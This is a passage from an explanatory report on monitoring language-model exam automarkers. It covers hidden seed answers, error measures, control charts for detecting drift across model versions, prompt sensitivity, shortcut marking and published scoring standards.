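Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next, so the maker's record could not have predicted the direction of the change. The human marks in the study came from websites where students submit practice essays, which makes them an unreliable standard for judging whether any one model is too harsh. This matters little when comparing versions, because both versions in a pair marked the same essays. However, Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service and could not separate changes in a model from changes in the software that ran it.

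Fox and colleagues found similar differences between models on GCSE-style English essays. The models' errors were about equally scattered, but some models were harsher overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest, as it was on the Brazilian essays. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, was one of the most neutral models on the GCSE essays but the most severe of 11 on a set of English-language essays in Sunkavalli's study. A board therefore has to measure a model's severity on the exam in question and cannot rely on a published test to correct for it.

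Models are replaced often. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, counts five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026 and recommends checking any score threshold again for each version. A model that marks one summer's exams may well be gone by the next. It can even become unavailable partway through a job, as when Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

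That change was at least obvious, because the service refused the requests. Williamson warns that providers may update a model without notice, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) concludes that anyone who uses a model as a judge must keep revalidating it. A board can reduce the risk by insisting on a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, or by running a model from files the board holds itself.

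The board's own staff can change the automarker too. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), GPT-4o marked physics exams alongside four people. Its reliability, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect consistency, was between 0.90 and 0.92 when the prompt contained no marked example, and fell as low as 0.78 when it contained one. Changing the temperature mattered less. Sunkavalli likewise found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 shifted average severity by no more than 9 points in 1,000. But *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution* reports that changing the temperature often reduced the correlation between a model's two sets of marks to between 0.6 and 0.7. These results may not conflict, because an average can stay the same while individual marks rise and fall. Since candidates are affected by their individual marks, the board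 should treat any change of setting as a change of marker.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

A candidate's mark depends on everything that happens to the answer between the exam hall and the results. If a board only ran its seeds through the model the week before marking starts, it would not test the rest of that process.

AQA learned this in 2010 with human markers. That summer it extended on-screen marking to exams in which candidates wrote in a separate answer booklet and put the question numbers in the margin. Software used these numbers to cut each scanned script into images called clips, one for each answer. Some clips were missing part of the answer, so examiners could not see or mark that part. When schools asked for a re-mark, the second examiner worked from the same clips and missed the same material. Ofqual's *Inquiry into the Failure of Part of AQA's GCSE* (2011) found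 that 3,353 candidates had received wrong marks and 622 qualification grades were incorrect. Staff had found unmarked work in July but treated it as isolated incidents. The board recognised a general problem only in September, after schools had asked to see whole scripts.

Ordinary seeds could easily have missed this fault. If senior examiners choose a seed from the clips, they base the definitive mark on the same incomplete answer that the examiner later sees, so the two marks agree. To catch the fault, senior examiners have to mark from the full script, and the seed has to enter the system as a raw scan, before any software cuts it into clips.

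The need is greater with an automarker. In Pearson's software, an examiner who notices that an answer runs off the edge of the image can send it to a supervisor under the heading "Out of Clip". An automarker may simply return a low mark, unless the board has built in a way for it to report a problem. Its live system also has more stages that can go wrong. Handwriting recognition may turn a correct "7" into a "1". A server may process answers in larger batches on a busy evening than it did in the morning's test. The provider may change the model during the marking period. Seeds that pass through the entire live system at random times are exposed to each of these problems.

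A seed also has to reach the model in the same form as a live answer. Hajizada and colleagues' automarker processes two to four linked questions in one request, so that it can judge a later answer in light of an earlier one. A seed for a single item would be unlike anything such a system receives in live marking, so the board would have to insert the linked answers together. The software also must not store the mark from a seed's first run and return it on the second, as programs often do to save money on repeated requests. Otherwise the seed would appear perfectly stable because the model had marked it only once.

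### Seeds the automarker has already seen

Pearson tells its senior examiners to put each answer into the practice, qualifying or seed pool and never move it to another. An examiner who had already seen an answer in practice, with its definitive mark attached, might simply remember the mark.

The equivalent mistake with an automarker is to use a seed as an example in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data. If the prompt includes an answer along with its mark of 6, the model can mark that answer correctly by copying, so its success is no evidence of how it would mark an answer it had not seen.

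Staff can spoil seeds by using them to refine the prompt. If they try a prompt on 50 seeds and keep rewording it to fix the failures until all 50 pass, they have fitted the prompt to those answers, and some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The board therefore needs one set of marked answers for building the automarker, another for qualifying it, and a third for live marking.

Even legitimate marked examples can make a seed test too easy. Yeadon and colleagues put five marked essays in the prompt, with average human marks between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20. The models' marks moved closer to the human average, but the models got no better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones. If the tolerance were two marks, an automarker that gave every essay 13 would pass the check on any seed with a definitive mark from 11 to 15, but fail it on seeds from the top and bottom of the range.

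Old seeds carry a further risk because boards publish some marked answers to help teachers, and a later model may have been trained on them. Sunkavalli tested for this by giving each model the first 150 words of an essay and checking whether it could continue with the student's own words. None showed signs of having memorised the essays, although Sunkavalli says the method is weak at detecting memorisation. New answers from this summer's exam are safer if the board's contract forbids the model's provider from training on them.

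### A schedule for seeding an automarker

The human procedure tests examiners before they start and at random afterwards. An automarker needs both, plus a test after each change and one at the end.

| When | Which seeds | What the board does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Qualifying seeds that played no part in building the automarker | Fixes the version, prompt and settings, then marks each seed several times through the whole live system |
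| During the run | Hidden seeds at random among the live answers, plus a small fixed set every day | Compares the marks with the definitive ones and records the version and time of every mark |
| After any change | The fixed set, then fresh qualifying seeds | Pauses live marking, compares old and new marks on the fixed set, and restarts only if the automarker qualifies again |
| After the run | The fixed set once more, and new seeds from answers that arrived late | Checks for changes since the last test before releasing results |

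Hidden seeds and the fixed set serve different purposes. Hidden seeds should cover as many kinds of answer as possible, and senior examiners can keep adding to them. Janison's software lets a board turn any marked answer into a seed while marking is under way. The fixed set consists of the same answers every day, so a sudden shift in its marks cannot be due to the answers. Sunkavalli used a fixed set of 12 essays to watch for changes during the study. In a separate calculation, 20 essays marked by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

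To compare two versions of the marker, the board needs marks from the old version, which may no longer be available when the new one arrives. It should therefore store the old version's marks on the fixed set from the first day, with several runs for each answer, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for a difference between versions.

Every live mark also needs a record. Hajizada and colleagues' system stores the model, the time and a code that identifies the exact mark scheme with each question it grades. If the marks on the fixed set shift on a Thursday, the board can use such records to find every answer the automarker has marked since Wednesday's test and re-mark them if it chooses. When a fault affects only a certain kind of answer, it is harder to work out which marks are wrong. With a human examiner, a failed seed after a run of passes suggests that something went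 wrong recently, but an automarker may have been mishandling that kind of answer since the first morning if no earlier seed tested it.

Money is unlikely to limit seeding. The 110,571 requests in Sunkavalli's study cost about $460, or less than half a cent each, so 5,000 extra seed markings would have cost around $20. Senior examiners' time is scarcer, because they have to mark a new set of qualifying seeds for every change of version, and a change in the middle of a marking run gives them only days to do it. A board can prepare by setting aside spare qualifying seeds before the run begins.

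## How a deviation from the correct mark is detected

Each time the automarker marks a seed, the overseer gets one signed error, the automarker's mark minus the definitive mark. A single error is weak evidence of a problem, because even good examiners sometimes differ from the definitive mark. The overseer therefore needs many seeds to judge whether the automarker is marking worse than usual, and by how much. Suppose 200,000 candidates answer an item worth 8 marks, and the senior examiners have set a tolerance of 1 mark.

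### Measures of error

If *e* is the signed error on one seed and *n* is the number of seeds, the overseer can calculate:

- mean signed error = sum of *e* ÷ *n*
- mean absolute error = sum of the sizes of *e*, ignoring sign ÷ *n*
- out-of-tolerance rate = number of seeds where the size of *e* exceeds the tolerance ÷ *n*

These can give very different pictures of the same marking. Imagine three automarkers that each mark ten seeds for the 8-mark item.

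| Automarker | Signed errors | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Out-of-tolerance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One −4, nine 0s | −0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| B | Four −1s, six 0s | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |
| C | Two −1s, two +1s, six 0s | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

A, B and C have the same mean absolute error, although A made one very large mistake, B is harsh and C is slightly erratic. The out-of-tolerance rate reveals A's mistake but includes none of B's errors. The mean signed error reveals B's harshness but doesn't distinguish B from A, and it misses C's errors because they cancel out. The overseer needs all of these figures, and preferably the list of errors as well.

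These figures can be small. Based on Rhead and colleagues' counts for physics seeds in 2015, the examiners' mean absolute error was 0.06 marks and their mean signed error was about −0.002 marks. With a tolerance of one mark, the examiners' out-of-tolerance rate would be 0.6%.

Correlation does not reveal harshness or leniency in language models any more than it does in examiners. In Sunkavalli's study, the average marks of the harshest and the most lenient of the 12 models differed by 219 points out of 1,000, even though all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56.

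A marker with a mean signed error near zero can still be generous to weak answers and harsh on strong ones. On average, Sunkavalli's models marked the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this gap comes from chance errors in the human marks. An essay that a human happened to mark too high is more likely to land in the top group, where even a perfect marker would seem harsh on it. To avoid this effect, Sunkavalli grouped some English-language essays by one examiner's marks and compared the models with a second examiner. The pattern clearly held on two of the four sets of essays, but was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth.

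The overseer should therefore look at the errors separately for low, middle and high definitive marks, but interpret those at the ends of the scale cautiously. A marker cannot give more than 8 out of 8, so any error on an answer that deserves 8 must be too severe. Bell, Bramley and colleagues (2007), in *Quality control of examination marking*, point out that this can make an erratic marker look biased on very easy or very hard items. They also found that, on simulated marks, a simple model based on averages identified severe and lenient markers almost as well as a far more complicated one. Their method compares markers with each other, however, so a single automarker has to be compared with the definitive marks of the seeds instead.

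### Telling a fault from chance

Suppose the qualifying tests showed that 5% of the automarker's marks on the 8-mark item normally fall out of tolerance. In 50 seeds the overseer should expect two or three failures, but the number will vary by luck. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly *x* failures is

(number of ways to choose *x* seeds from 50) × 0.05^*x* × 0.95^(50 − *x*)

The total probability of six or more failures is about 3.8%, so six failures would be fairly good evidence that something has changed if the overseer were checking only one item.

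An exam may have 20 such items, each with its own 50 seeds. If nothing is wrong with the automarker, the chance that no item raises a false alarm is 0.962²⁰, or about 46%, so the chance that at least one item reaches six failures is about 54%. Checking every day instead of once would increase this chance further.

Boards accept far more false alarms than this with human examiners. Under the one-failure rule that Ofqual describes, an examiner who normally fails 5% of seeds has a 74% chance of being stopped at least once in 26 seeds. Stopping one examiner does little harm while colleagues carry on marking, but a false alarm about an automarker could hold up 200,000 answers.

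The board could wait for eight failures before raising the alarm. Alternatively, it could keep the limit at six, test any item that reaches it on 50 fresh seeds, and raise the alarm only if the automarker fails six of those too.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in 20 items | Chance of catching an item whose failure rate has risen from 5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 50 seeds | 54% | 78% |
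| 8 failures in 50 seeds | 6% | 48% |
| 6 failures in 50, then 6 in 50 fresh seeds | 3% | 61% |

The retest does better on both counts, and senior examiners have to prepare extra seeds only for the items that need them. Smaller faults are harder to detect. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, the eight-failure rule detects the change only 12% of the time. With 200 seeds and a limit of 20 failures, which gives a similar rate of false alarms, the chance of detecting it is a little over half.

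Detecting a deviation this way depends on knowing the item's normal failure rate. If that rate were 0.6%, two failures in 50 seeds would be about as surprising as six failures would be at a rate of 5%. *Seeds of Doubt* (Pinot de Moira, 2013), an analysis of seeding for the exam board AQA, notes that errors are likely to come from the item and the mark scheme as well as from the examiner. A single limit for the whole exam would repeatedly flag difficult items and miss real faults on easy ones.

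### What a clean record rules out

If the automarker marks 100 different random seeds and all its marks fall within tolerance, it may still be marking some live answers out of tolerance. Let *p* be the true share of live answers that it marks out of tolerance. The chance of no failures in 100 seeds is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.95%. A higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 2.95% the 95% upper limit on *p*. Dividing 3 by the number of seeds gives a quick approximation of this limit.

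A rate of 2.95% across 200,000 answers is about 5,900 answers. The true number of bad marks could be zero, but the seeds can't rule out several thousand. Even this limit holds only if the seeds resemble the live answers.

The same reasoning gives the chance of catching a fault that affects only one kind of answer. Suppose the automarker ignores anything written after a crossed-out passage, and 2% of candidates (4,000 people) lose marks because of it. The chance that at least one of *n* random seeds is affected is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

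| Different seeds | Upper limit after a clean record | Bad marks that could remain among 200,000 | Chance that a fault in 2% of answers affects a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11,600 | 64% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,900 | 87% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4,000 | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 99.8% |

The seeds have to be different answers. If the board runs 30 seeds five times each, it gets 150 marks, but the chance that at least one seed contains a crossed-out passage is only 45%. With 150 different seeds, it would be 95%.

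Even when a seed contains the problem, the overseer may not notice. If 5% of marks are normally out of tolerance, the fault raises the total to about 6.9%, and the six-failure rule would then be triggered only 13% of the time. The overseer is more likely to notice the fault by reading every failed seed, since an answer that the automarker has cut short may look different from the usual borderline disagreement. On an item where seeds almost never fail, one failure is enough to prompt a closer look.

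### Shifts that stay within tolerance

An automarker can also be slightly harsh on many answers. Suppose it gives one mark too few on 30% of answers to the 8-mark item and marks the rest correctly. Its mean signed error is −0.3 marks, but every mark is within tolerance. If it does the same on ten such items, candidates lose an average of 3 marks out of 80, and the seed system records no failures.

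Real automarkers also make some random errors, so a shift of this size would push a few marks out of tolerance. Suppose that before the shift 60% of marks were exactly right, 35% were one mark out and 5% were two marks out, with the errors split evenly between severe and lenient. Taking a mark off 30% of answers at random would raise the out-of-tolerance rate from 5% to 9.5%. The six-failure rule would detect this shift only about a third of the time.

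The mean signed error is more sensitive because it uses every seed, including those that passed. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the signed errors divided by the square root of the number of seeds. If the standard deviation is 1 mark, which is high for this item, 50 seeds give a standard error of 1 ÷ √50, or about 0.14 marks. An observed mean of −0.3 is then 2.1 standard errors below zero. A marker with no real bias would have a mean at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

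With 50 seeds and the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, the board would detect a true shift of −0.3 only 56% of the time. It would need about 117 seeds to detect it 90% of the time. Marking the same seeds repeatedly barely helps. If nine-tenths of the variance in the errors comes from differences between answers and one-tenth from variation between runs, marking each of the 50 seeds 100 times instead of once reduces the standard error from 0.141 to 0.134.

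Random errors on different items partly cancel in a candidate's total, but a shift does not. For the physics exam papers in their 2016 report, Rhead and colleagues found that the expected difference for the whole paper was never more than 1.5 marks. Their method treats errors on different items as independent, which was reasonable because different examiners usually marked the different items. An automarker may mark the whole script, and if it misreads a candidate's handwriting on one page, it may do so on every page. If ten items have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 mark, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 marks. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total rises to 5.3 marks. The board would have to seed some whole scripts to find out whether an automarker's errors are correlated across items.

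### Comparing the automarker with its own earlier marks

Because the seeds stay the same, the overseer can test more precisely for change over time. The overseer subtracts the automarker's earlier mark on each seed from its new one, which cancels out any lasting quirk in how it marks that answer. This is why Sunkavalli needed only 20 essays to detect most version changes. Sunkavalli also tried tracking the level of agreement (QWK) instead of the average mark. With 20 essays, this detected the large change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 about 77% of the time, and it could not show whether the newer model was harsher or more lenient.

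*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends the same method, called trend scoring, for language models. If the candidates change, the board should update the set so that it represents them again.

The way the board picks answers for re-marking affects the result. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) examines sets in which the number of answers at each original mark is chosen in advance. Suppose a board includes many answers that the old automarker gave 8 out of 8. Some of them got the 8 by luck, so their marks will tend to fall when anyone marks them again, and the new version will look harsh even if nothing has changed. An ordinary test of the average difference can therefore find a shift that isn't there or miss a real one. The paper's simulations, with 50 to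 1,000 answers, support taking all the answers that first received a given mark and comparing their new marks with a *second* set of marks from the original period. A board that stored several runs from the old version already has this second set. Donoghue and Sgammato say the same problem arises when a board compares one scoring engine with another.

Human scoring does not always drift much between years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes one testing programme where the total effect of drift was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points.

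### When grade boundaries absorb a shift

A shift in marks doesn't always change anyone's grade. Exam boards in England decide after marking how many marks each grade requires, and they can use evidence from outside the exam. In 2026, for example, Ofqual told them to take results from the National Reference Test into account when setting some GCSE maths boundaries. If an automarker gives every candidate exactly 3 marks too few and the board lowers a boundary from 48 to 45, the same people get the grade.

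In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a study for the American testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that the average level of an engine's scores matters unless a later statistical step puts them on a common scale.

Moving the grade boundaries can correct for a shift in marks only if the shift affects all candidates equally. The shift is unequal if people mark some of the scripts, if the automarker changes version halfway through, or if it is harsh on one of two optional questions, because only the candidates who chose that question lose marks. If the automarker takes more marks off better answers, it narrows the spread of marks, and moving every boundary by the same amount cannot correct that.

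The average of −0.3 can be misleading. Bell and colleagues describe a marker who is severe on factual items because they do not credit some correct alternative answers. If 30% of candidates give such an answer, each of them loses a whole mark. Lowering the grade boundary would compensate everyone, including the 70% who lost nothing.

Some exams have a pass mark that is set in advance, so it isn't adjusted when marks shift. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Brazilian essays. With Nova Lite as the marker, 56% of all the essays failed although their human marks were high enough to pass. Correcting for the model's average harshness, which Sunkavalli estimated from 100 essays, reduced this to 10%. But another 16% now passed although their human marks were too low, so about a quarter of the essays still had a different result from the one their human marks gave.

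### A running total of small errors

The overseer could calculate the mean signed error for each batch of seeds as it arrives. The simplest way to monitor these means is a Shewhart chart, which plots each one and flags any that lies more than three standard errors from the expected value. It works well for sudden, large faults but is slow to reveal small ones, because it tests each batch separately.

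A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") keeps a running total instead. Wan and Keller (2023), in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, explain the method, which they use to find test-takers with unusual patterns of answers. For an automarker, let *Z* be a batch's mean signed error divided by its standard error. After each batch, the overseer updates two totals, which both start at zero:

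- lower total = previous lower total + *Z* + *k*, or 0 if that is above 0
- upper total = previous upper total + *Z* − *k*, or 0 if that is below 0

The lower total builds up when the automarker is harsh, and the upper one when it is lenient. The allowance *k* keeps small random errors from accumulating and is usually half the size of the shift the overseer wants to detect. The alarm goes off when either total is further than *h* from zero. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4 or 5.

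With ten different seeds in each batch and a standard deviation of 1 mark as before, the standard error is 1 ÷ √10, or about 0.32, so a shift of −0.3 marks lowers *Z* by about 1. In the following run, the automarker becomes harsher after the third batch, and *h* is 4.

| Batch | Mean signed error | *Z* | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.63 | 0 |
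| 4 | −0.3 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −1.26 | −1.21 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.32 | −1.03 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −1.58 | −2.11 |
| 8 | −0.3 | −0.95 | −2.56 |
| 9 | −0.4 | −1.26 | −3.32 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.63 | −3.45 |
| 11 | −0.5 | −1.58 | −4.53 (alarm) |

A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard errors would not have detected the change, because no single batch fell outside those limits. The lower total was last at zero after batch 3, which suggests that the change began with batch 4.

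On average, these settings detect a shift of this size after about nine batches and give a false alarm once every 168 batches. Raising *h* to 5 reduces false alarms to one every 465 batches but delays detection to about 11 batches. The Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 batches but takes around 50 to detect the shift.

Wan and Keller warn that the standard settings assume *Z* follows a normal distribution. Averages of ten errors may be close enough to normal on an 8-mark item, but they will not be on a one-mark item where nearly every error is zero. For the one-mark item, the board should find its limits by simulation, using the automarker's results from the qualifying tests.

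Testing organisations have more experience with Shewhart charts. *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues, 2011) describes their use in Maryland's state tests, where the charts tracked many statistics, including differences between one year's scorers and the next. Users of these charts usually add further warning signs, such as seven points in a row on the same side of the expected value. That rule would have raised the alarm at batch 10 in the example, though every added rule brings more false alarms. A chart can show the overseer where to look, but an unusual result may not be due to a fault. In 2001 the Maryland charts flagged unusually large differences between versions of a maths test, and the state's expert advisers found nothing to explain them.

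*Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* (Omar, 2010) introduced Shewhart charts for the averages and spread of raters' marks. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) applied control charts to human raters and to SpeechRater, an engine that scores spoken English. Such engines are much less likely than a hosted language model to change without the operator's knowledge.

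### When the program finishes in hours

Control charts suit work that goes on for weeks, but an automarker might mark all 200,000 answers in an afternoon. The chart would still get data early in the job. If seeds make up 5% of answers, nine batches of ten seeds arrive within about 1,800 answers, which a program that took five hours over the whole job would mark in under three minutes. An overseer who looked at the chart once an hour would be far too late, so the software would have to pause the marking automatically.

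The batches would soon repeat seeds, because a 5% rate means about 10,000 seed markings and no board will have that many different seeds. The chart should then use the difference between the automarker's mark on a seed and its usual mark on that seed. Otherwise, a batch that happened to contain several seeds the automarker always marks harshly would look like a change in its marking.

CUSUM also adds little if the automarker was harsh from the first answer, since a plain average over the qualifying seeds would show that before live marking began. Because results come out weeks after the exam, the board can wait until the run is over and analyse all the seeds together. A running total is still useful then for finding when a change began. CUSUM is probably most useful on the fixed set, from one day or exam session to the next, where small changes have time to build up.

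### Published standards for automated scores

None of these methods settles how much error is acceptable. The best-known standard comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. This Williamson is not the one who wrote Ofqual's working paper. As Casabianca and colleagues summarise them, the main criteria are:

- QWK, or the correlation, between automated and human scores of at least 0.70
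- a QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers
- a difference between the average automated and human scores of less than 0.15 standard deviations

A correlation of 0.70 means that the automated scores account for about half the variance in the human ones (0.70² = 0.49). The guidelines were for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests, a less demanding role than giving all the marks. Researchers still use them for language models. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) cites 0.70 as generally acceptable in live automated scoring and 0.80 as strong.

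A fixed QWK limit of 0.70 can reject marking that is as consistent as a human examiner's. In the GCSE benchmark by Fox and colleagues, the two examiners' QWK with each other was 0.65 in English and 0.69 in the sciences. The same limit would be far too lax for an item on which examiners agree almost perfectly, although the second criterion helps there.

An automarker could meet the limit on the average difference on every item and still exceed it on the paper as a whole. Suppose candidates' marks on the 8-mark item have a standard deviation of 2. A shift of 0.29 marks, slightly smaller than the shift of 0.3, is 0.145 standard deviations, which passes. If the automarker passed in this way on all ten items, it could still take 2.9 marks from the average candidate's total. If the standard deviation of the totals is 13 marks, that is 0.22 standard deviations, which fails. The board should therefore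 apply the limit to the total as well.

Casabianca and colleagues object that QWK depends on the quality of the human marks. They examine an alternative called PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean-squared error), which compares the automarker with the average mark that an answer would get from many examiners:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference from that average mark) ÷ (variance of those average marks)

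The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how well the automarker predicts the average mark that many examiners would give each answer. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than giving everyone the overall average. Nobody has many examiners' marks for every answer, but double marking a sample shows how much random error a single examiner makes. Suppose the average squared difference between the automarker's marks and one examiner's is 1.5, and the examiner's random error accounts for 0.5 of it. That leaves 1.0 for the automarker's error. If the variance of the many-examiner averages is 4, PRMSE is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

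The choice of measure can change whether the marking is judged acceptable. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item that would easily pass the 2012 criteria, with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but that has a PRMSE of only 0.25. However, PRMSE had no accepted threshold when they wrote, and it is no better at detecting a small uniform shift. A shift of 0.3 marks would lower the 0.75 in the example by only about 0.02, so the overseer still has to check the mean signed error separately.

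Joanna Williamson reports in the Ofqual paper that research and industry guidance agree that matching human marks is not enough to show that automated marking is valid, and that a program used as the sole marker needs stronger evidence than one used for quality checks. Ofqual has been wary of fixed limits even for human markers. Its 2018 update on marking consistency says that any threshold should take account of the subject, the type of assessment, how many exam papers it would flag, and whether the public would accept it.

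## What a good seed record leaves untested

Suppose an automarker has marked 150 different seeds without a failure, and its mean signed error is close to zero. Its out-of-tolerance rate is then probably below about 2%, but this estimate applies only to answers that resemble the seeds. Whether it can also mark other answers accurately depends partly on how it arrived at the right marks for the seeds.

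### Right marks for the wrong reasons

If an examiner marks 50 biology seeds correctly, the team leader can reasonably assume that the examiner understands the biology, because it would be hard to get 50 marks right otherwise. Someone who understands photosynthesis will also recognise a correct explanation in unfamiliar words, so the team leader can trust the examiner with answers that differ from the seeds.

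An automarker might get the same 50 marks right in some other way. Good answers tend to be longer and contain more technical vocabulary than weak ones, so a program could predict many marks from length and vocabulary alone. Williamson cites a 2024 guide to automated scoring by Dorsey and colleagues, who point out that a program's marks can correlate highly with people's even when the two depend on different features of the answers.

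Suppose an automarker judges answers only by their length, and its marks are within tolerance on 95% of them. An examiner who understands the subject but sometimes slips could have the same 5% failure rate. The examiner's slips could affect any candidate, whereas the automarker gives a wrong mark to nearly every candidate who writes good short answers. If the seeds include no good short answers, the overseer will not see this difference.

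Williamson gives the example of a system that bases its mark on the first half of an answer and ignores the rest. Many answers are probably about as good in the second half as in the first, so the marks would often be right. But students who corrected themselves or made their best point at the end would get lower marks than they deserved. Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence, and Williamson notes that this would be hard to show for an opaque system.

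Senior examiners can expose some of these shortcuts by choosing seeds in which the usual signs of quality mislead, such as a long answer with no content or one whose best point comes last. These seeds reveal only the shortcuts that the examiners think of. The board should leave them out of its estimate of the error rate.

Some evidence suggests that language models reward different things from human markers. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. For 608 of the assignments, the researchers measured 33 features of the text, including length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. These features and the university each assignment came from together accounted for 32% to 37% of the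 variation in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variation in the staff's marks.

Random error in the staff's marks explains some of that gap, since no feature of the text can predict it. But even if half the variation in the staff's marks were random, the features would account for only about 22% of the rest. The models gave higher marks to scripts with more complex sentences, while the staff's marks had no detectable relationship with sentence complexity. This is a correlation, so the models may have rewarded something else that often accompanies complex sentences. The staff's marks were also related to surface features, since the strongest predictor of both their marks and the models' was a combination of length and density of information.

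### How far a good result carries over

The same study shows that results at one university poorly predict results at another. On QWK, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best model or combination of models reached 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 was the best single model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of strong and weak students explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between those two universities. But each assignment had only one agreed staff mark, so less consistent human marking at Manchester Metropolitan could also have lowered agreement there.

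Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model and found none that suited all three. Adding the university's full marking criteria increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks out of 100 but made almost no difference to the other two models.

A change of prompt can do far more damage than that. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two computer-science exams at a Saudi university. In the first exam, on computer vision, two people graded each of 570 students, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash came within 1.64 marks of the two graders' average. The 17 open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run, had average errors ranging from 2.85 to 7.49 marks.

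The researchers then added three sentences telling the models to mark harshly and to give no partial credit for work that did not run correctly. The average error rose to 8 marks or more for 14 of the 17 open-weight models, and three of these gave nearly every student zero. Commercial models also became less accurate, but none failed this badly.

| Model | Average error, ordinary prompt (out of 35) | Average error, harsh prompt |
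|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight) | 7.49 | 20.29 |

A test with the ordinary prompt alone would not have revealed this. On the second exam, a machine learning exam taken by 1,038 students, the same three sentences made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. The seven had been marking too generously, and the harsh instruction happened to offset some of that. A board that made this change and then ran its seeds might have concluded that the prompt was an improvement, even though the same wording could ruin the marking of its next exam. A model's accuracy on one exam was also almost unrelated to its accuracy on the other, with a correlation of −0.07 across the 17 models.

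Further training largely removed the problem. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from both exams. Harsh prompts then changed the models' average errors by no more than 0.32 marks. A board with new questions would not have such answers when marking begins.

Question format matters too. In a physics study that first appeared in March 2026, Yeadon and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 with human markers. They measured how closely each model's ranking of the work matched the markers' ranking, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

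| Work | Amount | Agreement with human ranking, across models |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no model solution | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, with a model solution | 1,151 answers | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Scientific plots (three models only) | 1,400 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Essays, with marking guidance | 55 scripts | −0.10 to 0.05 |

The essay result is weak evidence about the models, because agreement between the human markers' rankings was only 0.05. The figures for exam and textbook questions may be too favourable, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers and real students make different mistakes. Even so, a board could not use an excellent record on short physics questions as evidence that the same model can mark physics essays.

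GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since superseded the OpenAI, Google and Claude models in these studies. Current models may well make fewer errors.

### Rare and unusual answers

Within a single item, unusual answers are the most likely to be missing from the seeds. Each kind may be very rare, but there can be many kinds. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unusual answer to an item, and each accounts for one answer in 2,000. Together they make up 5% of the answers, or 10,000 out of 200,000. A random set of 150 seeds would include about seven of the 100 kinds and leave the rest untested.

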